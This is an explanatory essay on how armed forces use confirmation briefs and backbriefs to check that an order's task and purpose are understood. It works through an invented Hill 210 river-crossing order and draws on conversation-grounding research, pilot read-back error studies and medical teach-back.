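# Confirmation briefs and backbriefs: checking that an order has been understood before it is carried out

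## How an order passes from commander to subordinate

Armed forces use confirmation briefs and backbriefs to check whether a subordinate has understood an order before anyone acts on it. In a confirmation brief, the subordinate restates the order to the commander right after receiving it. In a backbrief, the subordinate returns later with a plan and explains how the unit will carry out the order. An AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools) may similarly restate a request or propose a plan before it changes anything.

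The military checks exist because leaders at each level of command write their own orders. A battalion of several hundred soldiers consists of companies, a company consists of platoons, and a platoon consists of squads. The leader at each level reads the order from above, plans for their own unit, and issues a new order to the level below. According to *Combat Orders Foundations*, a Basic School handout for new Marine Corps officers, subordinate leaders use the task their superior gives them as their own mission statement.

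In the handout's worked example, a platoon has to destroy enemy forces on two objectives to keep them from interfering with the main attack by the rest of its company. The platoon commander assigns 2nd Squad one of the two objectives and repeats the reason almost word for word. If the platoon commander had got that reason wrong, the squad leader would have received a well-formed order with the wrong reason in it.

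The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staff officers, warns that a unit loses time if its commander and staff misread higher headquarters' plan. The consequences can be worse if no one notices the mistake.

### What an order contains

In an operation order, a commander tells subordinate units what to do, why, and how their parts fit together. The order has five paragraphs, which *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, lists as situation, mission, execution, sustainment (mostly supplies and support), and command and signal (who is in charge and how people communicate). According to The Basic School, a written operation order can be a page or two long or as thick as a phone book, and in the middle of a fight an order may be a few shouted instructions.

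The mission paragraph states a task, which is what the unit must do, and a purpose, which is why it must do it. The Basic School teaches officers to answer who, what, when, where and why, and it ranks "why" first, because a leader who knows the reason can change the method when things go wrong and the commander isn't there to ask. According to the U.S. Army's staff guide, who, where and when are straightforward to write, but the what and the why can confuse subordinates unless the writer states them clearly. The "what" can be confusing partly because task verbs such as "seize" and "secure" have military definitions that differ from the dictionary's, so two officers can use the same verb and mean different actions.

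A specified task is one that the higher headquarters explicitly assigns to the unit. An implied task is not stated in the order, but the unit must do it to accomplish the mission or a specified task. Staff officers find implied tasks by studying the order, the enemy and the ground. They may have to search for specified tasks too. Most are in the order's second and third paragraphs, but some are in annexes or in something the commander said aloud. Writers of orders also seem to bury tasks in the later paragraphs, since the staff guide advises them not to.

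An order also includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the result wanted, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army's command manual says that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and that soldiers two levels down should find the intent easy to remember. The manual also quotes Field Marshal William Slim, the British general, who recalled that dozens of operation orders went out in his name during the war, and that the only part he wrote himself was always the paragraph stating the intention.

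The two services disagree slightly about what belongs in that paragraph. The Basic School teaches its students to repeat the "in order to" clause from the mission statement and add how the commander means to exploit the enemy's weakness. The U.S. Army wants a broader purpose that connects the unit's operation to what the next higher commander is trying to achieve, rather than a repeat of the clause. The Army's version gives anyone testing a subordinate's understanding more to check, because the subordinate then has to understand the purpose of the task and the intent of the operation separately.

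Both services also prefer orders that set the result and leave the method to the subordinate, which the Army calls mission orders. To explain why, The Basic School quotes the German officer Adolf von Schell, who argued that only the commander on the ground can judge the conditions there, and that people who make their own decisions feel responsible for them. But the same handout recommends more detail for subordinates who are inexperienced or whom the commander doesn't know well.

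When an order leaves the method to the subordinate, the commander cannot tell from the order what the subordinate will do, and the result depends heavily on whether the subordinate has understood the purpose.

On 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, and get as far into the enemy's interior as he could, damaging the enemy's resources for war. In the passage that the U.S. Army's command manual prints, Grant declined to lay down a plan of campaign for Sherman, but asked him to submit his own as early as he could. Sherman replied on 10 April with a plan, and restated his instructions. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send any part of his command against Grant or against Nathaniel P. Banks, another Union general. In that passage, Grant had written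 only that he meant to work all parts of the army together, and Sherman had worked out what this required of him. The manual uses the reply to show that he understood Grant's intent.

### The Hill 210 order

The following order is invented. A battalion commander, a lieutenant colonel, has to get his unit over a river. The battalion's three companies include Company A, which will cross a bridge at 06:00, and Company B, under a captain. The enemy is holding a force in reserve some distance away, and Hill 210 overlooks the road which that reserve would most likely take to the bridge. At noon on the day before, the lieutenant colonel gives the captain this mission:

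> Company B seizes Hill 210 in order to stop the enemy reserve from striking Company A, the main effort, as it crosses the bridge at 06:00.

His intent for the whole operation has two sentences:

> The purpose of this operation is to open a river crossing so that the brigade can continue its advance. At the end, Company A holds the far bank and the enemy reserve cannot reach the bridge.

The main effort is the unit the commander relies on most for success, and it has priority for support. Company B is therefore a supporting effort, and its hill matters only because of what happens at the bridge.

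The specified task, which comes before the words "in order to", is to seize Hill 210. Company B also has implied tasks. It has to reach the hill early enough to be in place by 06:00, which probably means moving at night. It then has to position its weapons to cover the road and stay until Company A is across. The order doesn't give a separate deadline for seizing the hill, which The Basic School's format would require. The only time given is for Company A's crossing, so an officer who writes down "seize Hill 210" and stops listening misses both the deadline and the reason for the task.

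Suppose the captain does lose the reason. She assumes that the battalion wants the hill as a lookout post, because commanders often want hills for that. She makes a sensible plan based on that assumption. One platoon will take the summit, set up observation and report what it sees, while the other two wait below, out of sight. She issues the order, and her platoon leaders turn it into orders for their squads. By evening more than a hundred people are preparing for the wrong task. If a platoon leader now restates his task to the captain, she will be satisfied, because his understanding matches hers. Only the lieutenant colonel could notice the mistake, and he can do so only if the captain tells him what she plans to do.

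The order itself contains one safeguard. In American practice, leaders are expected to know the plan two levels up, so a platoon leader in Company B should know what both the company and the battalion are trying to do. The Basic School requires an order to include at least the complete mission statement and desired end state of the commander one level above the one issuing it. A platoon leader who hears about the enemy reserve and the bridge may well ask why nobody is covering the road. But he hears the battalion's mission from the captain, and he has a better chance of catching what she missed if she reads it out as written, because a paraphrase is likely to give him her version of it.

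Understanding the purpose of an order still matters after the operation begins. Suppose the captain has understood the order and her company is on the hill at 05:40, but the enemy reserve sets off along a different road. She has done her task as ordered but is about to fail in its purpose. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), in a chapter that the Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced, describes such moments as a balance between dropping a good plan too soon and persisting too long with a failing one, and advises commanders to relate every action to the intent. The intent here is to keep the reserve from reaching the bridge, so the captain has grounds to move part of her company, or at least to warn Company A, without waiting for a new order.

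### From order to execution

The path from the battalion's order to the attack has seven steps, and the two checks are the second and the fourth:

1. The battalion commander issues the operation order to his company commanders.
2. Confirmation brief: before the captain leaves, the battalion commander asks her, in effect, "What have I told you to do, and why?"
3. The captain plans. She studies the ground and the enemy, works out the implied tasks and decides how to take the hill.
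4. Backbrief: the captain presents her plan to the battalion commander, who asks, in effect, "How are you going to do it?"
5. The captain issues her own operation order to her platoon leaders, who then go through the same steps with their squads.
6. The units rehearse. A rehearsal is a practice of the operation before execution, and it can be anything from talking the plan through over a map to running it with the whole force.
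7. The companies execute the plan.

A confirmation brief only restates the order, so the captain can give it at once, and it is most useful before any planning has been based on a mistake. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* (2019) lists confirmation briefs among the inputs to problem framing, the first step of planning. A backbrief has to wait until there is a plan to present, but it should come before the plan is turned into orders for three platoons. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a U.S. Army paper on how divisions plan in large-scale combat, places the back brief after the orders brief and before rehearsals. Harrell wants divisions to repeat this sequence for each phase of a campaign, in a shorter form and over digital links, which suggests that the Army expects to keep using the checks in a fast-moving war.

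The U.S. Army's staff guide describes a "quick confirmation brief" that a commander holds with their own staff within ten minutes of receiving an order. Each staff section names the major tasks and limits it has spotted. This is useful, but the term can mislead, because the officer who wrote the order is not there to correct a misreading that the whole staff shares.

In real operations, the seven steps often overlap. A commander who knows that an order is coming usually sends a warning order first, a preliminary notice that lets subordinates begin to prepare. The two levels then plan at nearly the same time, which saves time. George C. Marshall, reviewing American orders from the First World War, found many that were excellent in form but reached the troops too late to affect what they did, while cruder instructions arrived in time to be useful. The Basic School teaches its students this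 finding, along with a rule that a commander should leave most of the available time to subordinates.

So the captain may well have begun thinking about Hill 210 before noon, based on a message that gave little more than the hill's name and the general timing. In that case, she already has a partial plan and a guess about what the hill is for when she arrives to hear the full order.

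## The confirmation brief: restating the task and its purpose

Once the lieutenant colonel has given the Hill 210 order, he needs to find out what the captain heard. In a confirmation brief, she tells him. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations* (1997), a manual for commanders and their staffs, lists what a subordinate leader has to cover:

- the commander's intent, as the subordinate understands it
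- the unit's specific task and purpose
- how the unit's mission relates to the missions of the other units in the operation

Under the 1997 definition, subordinate leaders routinely give a confirmation brief immediately after receiving any instructions, including full operation orders and fragmentary orders (short orders that change earlier ones). If the lieutenant colonel calls at midnight to move the crossing to 05:00, the captain restates that change too.

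The Army has issued newer staff manuals since then, but officers still teach much the same contents. *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me* (Crissman, 2022) gives a version with four parts. Crissman, a retired major general who led an 850-soldier battalion task force in Iraq, expects subordinates to explain why the operation is happening, state their unit's task and purpose, describe what the neighbouring units will be doing, and say what success will look like from their own unit's position. The last part isn't in the 1997 list, and it is harder to answer by repeating the order. The lieutenant colonel described the end state for the whole battalion, so the captain has to work out what that means for her company on the hill.

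### How a commander runs one

Subordinates normally give the brief where they received the order, before they go back to their units. *Types of Rehearsals* (1991), from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, advises that nobody should leave until they can restate the mission. This applies to logisticians as well as to commanders of fighting units, because a supply officer who has misheard which company is the main effort may send the ammunition to the wrong one.

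A map, sketch or model of the ground helps because pointing to it can expose a misunderstanding that would go unnoticed in speech. If there are two roads near Hill 210, the captain and the lieutenant colonel can both say "the road" and mean different ones, and neither may notice until the captain points to the one she means. In *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, part of a 1998 newsletter, the Center suggests that a sergeant in the command post draw several sketch maps on butcher paper while the commander is still giving the order, so that they are ready when the subordinates speak.

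Crissman describes a brief he held in early 2007 in Anbar Province. His soldiers and the Iraqi police were about to clear a city and set up three joint police stations in its most dangerous parts. After he and his staff gave the order, he gathered his six subordinate commanders around a large map of the city and had each of them confirm what he had asked them to do. He started with the commander of the main effort, then went through the supporting efforts in turn. The commanders looked at their notes where the exact wording mattered, but otherwise spoke from memory while pointing at the map.

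According to Crissman, each subordinate should need only a few minutes. Six commanders at four minutes each would take 24 minutes, with five of them listening at a time. He thought the listening was useful because the commanders learned more about the whole operation and could notice where their parts didn't fit together. The discussion also helped him refine his own guidance.

In the Hill 210 case, the commander of Company A would be listening. He is about to take his soldiers across a bridge, so he has a strong reason to object if he hears that Company B is going up the hill to look around. But having the main effort speak first, as Crissman did, has a drawback. If the Company A commander mentions that Company B will keep the enemy reserve off him, the captain may change what she was going to say, and the lieutenant colonel can't tell whether she had understood the order or is just repeating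 what she heard.

Crissman reports that the operation succeeded even though many of its actions didn't go as planned, and he gives the briefs part of the credit. His account is good evidence of how the briefs worked but weaker evidence that they contributed to the success, because he had no similar operation without briefs for comparison and he now teaches the technique to business executives.

*Types of Rehearsals* also recommends restatements when a unit has a new commander or staff member, and when people are tired. An article on orders delivery from The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, says small-unit leaders often give orders in the middle of the night to people who are tired, hungry and affected by the weather.

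### Why it comes before planning

According to *Rehearsal Scripts*, an appendix to the 1998 newsletter, subordinates who receive an order need time to analyse the mission, develop and compare possible courses of action, and publish their own order. For the captain, all of this work depends on how she has read her mission. In a handbook on the Army's planning process, the Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues. The warning is about staffs who don't know the process well, but a misread purpose causes growing trouble in the same way.

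Company A is due to cross eighteen hours after the order. Under the common one-third rule, the captain may use six of those hours and leaves the rest to her platoon leaders. If the lieutenant colonel discovers at 12:10 that she has the wrong purpose, she has lost ten minutes, but if he discovers it at 17:00, when she presents her plan, she has used five of her six hours. She then has to make a new plan in an hour or take time from her platoon leaders, who still have to plan, give their own orders and move at night. In practice she may have less time, since the Cove article reports from experience that commanders often ignore the one-third rule outside courses and assessed exercises.

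But someone asked right away has had little time to think. The 1991 newsletter places the restatement at the orders meeting, but adds that it normally happens after the leaders have had a chance to consider what they have to do. It also sets a higher standard than the 1997 manual, because it requires company commanders and platoon leaders to identify every specified and implied mission, as well as the critical tasks. For Hill 210, the list would include implied tasks such as the night move, and the captain could hardly produce it as soon as the lieutenant colonel stopped talking.

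The 1997 definition doesn't require the list of tasks. This makes the brief quick enough to hold immediately, but also a weaker test. The captain can give a good confirmation brief without having noticed that she needs to move at night, and the lieutenant colonel won't find out until seeing her plan.

### Different names for the same check

In 1991, the Center for Army Lessons Learned called both checks "backbriefs". In the "first use", subordinates told the commander what he wanted them to do and why. In the "second use", after they had planned, they told him how they would do it. The Army put nearly the same text into a fire support manual, in an appendix called *Backbriefs*, adapted for the fire support officer, who plans a unit's artillery and mortar fire. In that version, each company commander should also have the company's own fire support officer restate the task before the company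 issues its order.

Using one word for both checks made it harder to know what units were doing. *Types of Rehearsals* reports as a problem that 38 percent of the task forces at the Army's combat training centers used backbriefs as their only form of rehearsal. That figure could include both units whose leaders had presented detailed plans and units whose leaders had only repeated the order, and the two groups would have been prepared very differently.

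In 1997, the U.S. Army gave the two checks separate names. It kept "backbrief" for the one in which the commander learns how subordinates intend to accomplish their mission and looks for problems in their concept and his own. The Center followed the new manual in its 1998 newsletter and admitted that earlier doctrine had been inconsistent. One manual from 1992 described six types of rehearsal, and another from the same year described three levels. According to *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, these were techniques, such as using a map or a sketch. The newsletter instead defines each type by its purpose and its place in the planning timeline, which explains why the Army counts a confirmation brief as a rehearsal even though nobody practises anything. The newsletter still uses the old term "briefback" for the restatement in its tip about butcher paper.

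Some veterans still call a confirmation brief by its older name, the back brief. In The Fivecoat Consulting Group's *The Back Brief*, the leader explains the plan and the team then says it back in its own words, which the 1997 manual calls a confirmation brief. According to the firm, a team in Afghanistan did this after every operation order, and had to do it in Pashto, Dari and English on combined missions with the Afghan police and army.

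U.S. Marine Corps teaching uses the confirmation brief for some of the purposes that the Army assigns to the backbrief. In *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a page from a Marine Corps University online lesson, a commander explains that he learns from the brief how his subordinates understand his intent and how they plan to accomplish the mission. He and his staff can also look for gaps in the plan and for discrepancies between his plan and those of his subordinates. In *8-22 Confirmation Brief*, from the same lesson, the brief comes after the transition brief and transition drills, which are used to hand a finished plan to the people who will execute it. The narrator calls the confirmation brief a source of "last minute feedback".

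A Marine captain would therefore need at least a partial plan before giving this brief. She may well have one, because the two levels often plan at the same time. But if she has misunderstood the purpose, she may already have spent hours on the wrong plan. The Army holds its brief earlier to prevent this. Marine practice may be less uniform than this lesson suggests, since the 2019 Marine planning guide puts the brief before planning. An Army officer who has to give a confirmation brief at a Marine headquarters would do well to ask whether to bring a plan.

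Australian Army writers use "back brief" for the check on the plan. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that a leader should learn from a flawed plan "virtually", in the back brief, because executing it wastes resources and teaches subordinates bad lessons. The Cove article recommends checking subordinates' understanding of an order with a full rehearsal if there is time. If there isn't, the commander can ask "confirmatory questions" about the intent or about each subordinate's part in the plan. These questions deal with much the same material as the Army's confirmation brief, but the commander chooses them, so a subordinate may never have to explain something the commander didn't think to ask about.

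### Restating the Hill 210 order

Suppose again that the captain takes the hill for a lookout post. Her turn comes, and she says:

> The battalion is opening a river crossing so that the brigade can continue its advance. My company seizes Hill 210 before 06:00 tomorrow and holds it, so that the battalion can see what the enemy is doing.

This sounds competent. She names the right hill and the right time, and her first sentence repeats the lieutenant colonel's intent almost word for word. A commander who was tired or had two more companies to hear from might well accept it and move on.

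If he compares her answer with the three contents, he finds more errors. She has given only half of his intent, leaving out the end state, in which the enemy reserve cannot reach the bridge. Her task is correct, but her purpose is wrong. She hasn't mentioned another company, although her mission is meant to protect one. This omission is probably the easiest error to notice, because he only has to listen for Company A rather than judge her wording.

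He could read the mission statement to her again, but she has already heard it once and come away with the lookout post. He asks her who will be on the bridge at 06:00, and what could reach them there if her company weren't on the hill. Then he corrects her directly:

> You're on that hill to stop the enemy reserve, not to watch. They'll probably use the road below it to get at Company A on the bridge.

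If she answers "Yes, sir" and he leaves it at that, he knows no more about what she has understood than he did when he finished giving the order. So he has her restate the mission again:

> You want a crossing open so that the brigade can continue its advance. At the end, Company A holds the far bank and the enemy reserve can't get to the bridge. Company B seizes Hill 210 to stop the reserve from striking Company A during its 06:00 crossing. Company A is the main effort and needs us covering that road before its first soldiers are on the bridge. You haven't given me a separate time for the hill, so I'll plan to be ready before 06:00.

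This time she covers all three contents. The first part stays close to the order, and the sentence about covering the road is her own. Using her own words may not show that she has understood, but it gives the lieutenant colonel something to agree with or correct. In her last sentence, she also points out that he never set a deadline for taking the hill, so he can now confirm her assumption or give her a time.

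She hasn't said which route she'll take or where she'll put her weapons, and she shouldn't yet, because she hasn't studied the ground. If she began assigning platoons to parts of the hill, the lieutenant colonel should stop her. He would hear those details in the backbrief.

### "Any questions?" and coordination

Many commanders finish an order by asking whether there are any questions. This works when subordinates know they have missed something. If the captain didn't catch a radio frequency, she can ask for it. But she thinks she knows what the hill is for, so she has no questions about it. Another captain might stay silent because he is exhausted or doesn't want to look slow in front of the other company commanders. In both cases, the lieutenant colonel hears the same silence he would hear from someone who had understood everything.

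The Cove article suggests that a commander can also get some reassurance by delivering the orders confidently and looking the recipients in the eye. That would not have helped here, because the captain was sure she had understood the lieutenant colonel and would have looked straight back at him.

The brief is also easily confused with coordination, in which units arrange the details of working together. *Types of Rehearsals* distinguishes them by who takes part. Anyone, of any rank, can and should coordinate, whereas the restatement is mainly a tool for the commander. The captain of Company B might agree with the commander of Company A on radio frequencies, signals for recognising each other in the dark, and the area into which her soldiers must not fire, all without discussing why she is on the hill. He might notice her mistake by chance, but he didn't write the order, and if they disagree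 about what it means, they have to go back to the lieutenant colonel.

In Crissman's brief the two activities overlapped, because his commanders, looking at the map together, saw where they would need each other's help and could begin arranging it. The lieutenant colonel can allow this too, but letting the captain finish her restatement first is safer. Otherwise they may start discussing frequencies and signals before anyone notices that she plans to set up a lookout post.

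## What counts as evidence of understanding

In her confirmation brief, the captain put the purpose of the Hill 210 order into her own words, so the lieutenant colonel could reasonably let her start planning. He learned more from this than he would have from "Understood, sir", though he could have learned still more by asking her another question.

### Four ways to respond to an order

If the captain acknowledges the order with "Understood, sir", the lieutenant colonel learns that she noticed him speaking and isn't aware of any problem. She would have said the same thing if she had wrongly believed the hill was a lookout post.

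If a subordinate repeats the mission word for word, the commander learns that she heard the details correctly, such as "210" rather than "201" and 06:00 rather than 16:00. He still doesn't know what she takes the words to mean, because people with good memories can repeat a sentence even in a language they don't speak.

A paraphrase is better evidence that a subordinate has understood an order than a word-for-word repetition. To tell her commander "I'm up there to keep the reserve off Company A while it's on the bridge", she has to find other words that fit the meaning. But some paraphrases take very little understanding, such as changing "stop" to "halt" and leaving the rest alone.

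A subordinate can also show understanding by applying the order to a case it doesn't mention, since she can't answer by repeating the commander's words. Suppose he asks what she would do if fog hid the road from the summit at 05:30. If she thinks the hill is a lookout post, she will probably say she'd report the problem and send a few soldiers lower down to watch. If she knows she has to stop the reserve, she will want to move her weapons to where they can still block the road.

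The commander has to choose the new case carefully. If he asks his subordinate what she would do on finding enemy soldiers on the summit, she will say "attack" whichever way she has read the order, and he learns nothing about whether she understands its purpose. A new case reveals a misreading only if it leads to a different answer, so he needs some idea of how she might have gone wrong. A bad answer is also ambiguous, because she might understand the purpose but be a poor tactician.

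### Grounding: how speakers establish that they have understood each other

Psychologists have studied the same problem in ordinary conversation. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that after a speaker presents an utterance, the listener still has to accept it by giving evidence of having understood it. They call this process grounding. It ends when both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. That standard might be low for gossip and high for an address.

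Clark and Schaefer took their examples from a collection of everyday British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded in and around universities. In one, a man asks who evaluates a property, and the woman he is talking to names the building society's surveyor. He had meant to ask who decides the selling price, so he rejects her answer and rephrases the question. She thought she had understood him, so she had no reason to ask him to repeat it. If she had only nodded, he wouldn't have known that she had misunderstood the question.

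The paper lists five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- The listener keeps paying attention.
- The listener goes on to a relevant next contribution, such as answering the question.
- The listener acknowledges the speaker with a nod or an "uh huh".
- The listener demonstrates what they have understood, for instance with a paraphrase.
- The listener repeats the speaker's words exactly.

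This list ranks exact repetition above paraphrase, which seems to contradict the Hill 210 example. But Clark and Schaefer also distinguish between hearing an utterance correctly and understanding what the speaker meant. Repetition is excellent evidence of correct hearing, which is nearly all a telephone number requires. Paraphrase is better evidence that someone has understood the purpose of an order, because they could hear every word correctly and still misunderstand it.

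The list does not include applying an instruction to a new case as a separate item. The closest item is the relevant next contribution, which is near the bottom, but an answer of that kind exposed the mistake about the property. How much a reply shows about understanding seems to depend on whether someone who had misunderstood would have answered differently.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people match the evidence of understanding to the content. People tend to repeat names and numbers exactly. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number they had just heard more than 70 percent of the time. To confirm which person or object is meant, the listener often points to it or describes it differently. An order has both kinds of content, so the captain should repeat "06:00" exactly and point to the road on the map. Neither technique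 suits the purpose of the order very well, because a purpose isn't a string to copy or an object to pick out.

A commander who relies on "Any questions?" is looking only for negative evidence, meaning signs that something has gone wrong. Clark and Brennan argue that people who looked only for such signs would often accept things with little justification, and that speakers normally want positive evidence too. Speaker and listener can also set different standards for understanding. In their example, a father teaching his five-year-old a game keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has understood. Like the boy, the captain saw nothing left to clear up after she received the order.

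A theoretical problem with this account is that if every contribution needs acceptance, and acceptance is itself a contribution, the conversation should never end. Clark and Schaefer reply that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before, until somebody carries on talking. Traum, a dialogue researcher, hypothesizes instead that an utterance that only refers back to an earlier one needs no acknowledgement. He adds that many utterances also do something new, which does need a response. The captain's restatement is one of these, because it tells the lieutenant colonel what she now intends to work towards. If he nods without listening, she will reasonably take the nod as approval.

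In medicine, the procedure explicitly includes the sender's reply. *Tool*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a "check-back", in which the recipient acknowledges a message and the sender confirms that the recipient has understood it accurately. Aviation researchers have measured how often the sender fails at this step.

### Read-back: errors caught and errors missed

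In a read-back, the receiver repeats a message to its sender, who checks it for errors. Pilots routinely read back headings, altitudes and radio frequencies to controllers. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used recordings from eight American en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) used recordings from eight facilities that handle aircraft arriving at and leaving airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined a smaller sample from one en route centre. Because analysts reviewed the recordings afterwards, they could count the errors that controllers had missed as well as those they had caught.

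| Study | Sample | Instructions | Read-back errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | 47 hours, between airports | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues | 48 hours, near airports | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 10 hours, between airports | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Pilots made an error in fewer than 1 percent of cases in all three samples. The share of errors that controllers missed varies much more, and two of the three figures are based on a handful of events. The 40 percent figure is based on the most errors. It also fits an earlier study of similar facilities, cited by Cardosi and colleagues, in which controllers corrected only about half of the errors.

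Some of the missed errors were large. In the 1993 sample, a controller told a pilot to descend to 12,000 feet, the pilot read back 2,000, and the controller gave the local altimeter setting without correcting the error. In the 1996 sample, a controller assigned a heading of 310 and a speed of 210, and the pilot swapped them in the readback. The controller missed the swap, probably in part because both numbers ended in "ten". The captain's first restatement had a similar fault. She named the right hill and time but gave the wrong purpose.

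Near airports, controllers missed 16 of 29 heading errors but only 3 of 14 altitude errors. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers may have caught the altitude errors more easily because they routinely assign the same altitudes. They also warn that people tend to hear what they expect. If the captain leaves out the enemy reserve, the commander may fill it in without noticing, because he knows his own order so well.

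In the recordings made near airports, pilots asked the controller to repeat all or part of a message 127 times because they knew they had missed something, and they read something back wrongly 81 times. So asking for questions probably brings out many problems, but it misses many others. Some of the pilots who made those 81 errors may have been unsure, since some pilots read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will correct them.

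Pilots sometimes say only "roger" instead of reading an instruction back, which gives the controller nothing to check. In the 1993 sample, one pilot did this after an instruction to change frequency, then had to call back to get the right one. Even a correct read-back doesn't guarantee the right action. In the 1996 sample, a pilot read a frequency back correctly and then dialled the wrong one.

Near airports, messages with four or more pieces of information made up 26 percent of the read-backs but 51 percent of the errors. Cardosi advises controllers that two short messages may work better than one long one when the pilot isn't expecting a long one. Clark and Brennan describe people doing this unprompted, giving an address in small pieces and waiting for the listener to repeat each one. An operation order is usually far longer than any of these messages, so a commander might do well to have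 the captain restate his intent first, then respond before she restates her own task.

Hospitals have borrowed the read-back from aviation. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of it at three healthcare organisations. When laboratory staff telephoned with critical test results, they asked whoever answered to repeat the message. They detected and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5 percent). Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 in 95.

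The request and the repetition took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or just under three hours for all 822 calls. That is about six minutes for each error corrected, which seems very little time for a critical test result. But the 29 errors are only the ones someone noticed. If a nurse repeated a wrong number and the caller missed it, the error probably isn't in the count, and judging by the aviation recordings, there could have been several of these.

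All four studies measured communication errors. They are good evidence that read-backs reveal errors, but they don't show how many accidents or injuries this prevented.

### Teach-back, recall and health

Repeating a message may also leave the receiver knowing more. *Read-back improves information transfer in simulated clinical crises* (Boyd, Cumin and colleagues, 2014) reports a benefit of this kind, though in simulated emergencies rather than real ones. People may remember a message better because they have said it aloud, even if they had heard it correctly. A commander would welcome this side effect, but it wouldn't make the restatement a better test of understanding.

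Doctors use a check closer to the confirmation brief, called a teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain instructions in their own words. *Closing the loop* (2003), a study of this kind of checking led by the physician Dean Schillinger, starts from earlier findings that patients may recall or understand as little as half of what their doctors tell them.

Schillinger's team recorded visits at a public hospital's clinics between 38 doctors and 74 English-speaking patients who had diabetes and poor health literacy. According to the University of California, San Francisco press release *Simple communication technique could help diabetes patients* (2003), the doctors checked whether patients had recalled or understood new ideas in only 20 percent of visits, although the advice to check was particularly strong for these patients. The figure measures only how often doctors asked, and some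 may have been checking memory rather than understanding.

The team also wanted to know whether checking was associated with better health, and the title of the press release suggests that it might be. But the researchers observed what doctors chose to do and didn't assign some of them to check. Doctors who check may also be more careful in other ways or have more time. Even if checking does improve health, the reason may be that the doctor corrected a misunderstanding, that the patient remembered the advice better after explaining it, or that the patient simply felt that the doctor cared. Teach-back would be a good test of understanding only if it had revealed misunderstandings.

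### From headings and test results to a commander's intent

The aviation results are the most precise but the furthest from what a commander needs to know. Pilots already know what a heading is, so their errors usually come from mishearing or misremembering a number. A perfectly attentive controller could catch all of these errors by comparing the pilot's words with the instruction. The captain heard every word about Hill 210 correctly but still misunderstood the purpose. If she had repeated the mission word for word, an equally attentive lieutenant colonel would have found no error.

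The listener's job is also harder with an order. A controller only has to notice whether two numbers match. There are many acceptable ways to restate an intent, and many wrong restatements also sound acceptable. The lieutenant colonel has to decide whether "so that the battalion can see what the enemy is doing" is a loose version of his purpose or a different purpose. Commanders probably miss a larger share of errors than controllers, but none of these studies measured the difference.

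The low error rates between pilots and controllers don't carry over to the captain either. Pilots and controllers exchange the same few types of message in standard phrases thousands of times, while the captain has never had this order before. A pilot also loses little by asking a controller to repeat something, but a captain who asks her commander to repeat part of an order admits in front of her peers that she didn't follow him.

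Teach-back is a better comparison, because the patient has to explain something in their own words and then act on it without the doctor. But the study of diabetes patients mostly shows how rarely doctors check understanding, which doesn't help us judge how reliable the patients' answers are.

### "She can restate it, so she understands it"

A commander who accepts a good restatement is relying on an argument that he would rarely spell out:

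1. The captain's restatement sounds right to the lieutenant colonel.
2. If it sounds right to him, it is right.
3. She means the same thing by the words as he does.
4. She is telling him what she really thinks.
5. If she has the right idea of the order now, she will also know what it requires when the situation changes.
6. Therefore, she understands the order.

The lieutenant colonel only observes that the restatement sounds right, and he has to assume the rest. The aviation recordings are direct evidence that listeners often miss errors, and how much a restatement helps depends on how many the commander notices. Suppose that 10 captains in every 100 misunderstand an order. If the commander asks whether they have understood, all 100 say yes, and 10 percent are wrong. If he has them restate it and misses 40 percent of the errors, as controllers did near airports, he passes 94 captains, of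 whom 4 are wrong, which cuts the risk by more than half. But if he misses 8 of the 10 errors, he passes 98 captains, and about 8 percent of them are wrong, which is hardly better than asking whether they have understood.

A subordinate can also repeat a term correctly while misunderstanding it. Suppose a new platoon leader tells the captain, correctly, that Company A is the main effort, but he thinks this means the company that will do the hardest fighting. His statement is true, so she has no reason to correct him. She could ask him who should get the artillery if his platoon and Company A both call for it at 05:55. If he says it should go to whoever is losing more soldiers, she learns he doesn't know that the main effort has priority for support. Even trained officers sometimes define the same tactical term differently.

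Rank can also keep a subordinate from voicing doubts about an order. Suppose another platoon leader doubts that his soldiers can carry their machine guns up the hill in the dark before 06:00. He restates his task and purpose perfectly but keeps the doubt to himself because he doesn't want to argue with the captain. She can rightly conclude that he understands the order, but not that he agrees he can carry it out. Traum separates understanding from agreement, since a listener can accept an utterance as understood without agreeing to it. To learn about the doubt, the captain has to ask a separate question, such as what might make him late.

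A subordinate can also hide confusion by repeating what he was told. If the captain has just corrected him in front of the others, the quickest way for him to end the exchange is to repeat her last sentence. Asking "So you see why the road matters?" makes this worse because the question contains the expected answer. The question about the fog is better because he can't tell from it what she wants to hear.

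The captain's second restatement has some of this weakness. The lieutenant colonel had just told her about the reserve, the road and the bridge, so she could have built most of her answer from his correction. The restatement was still worth hearing, but it would have been stronger evidence had it come before his correction. Asking her about a new case would have been most useful to him at that point.

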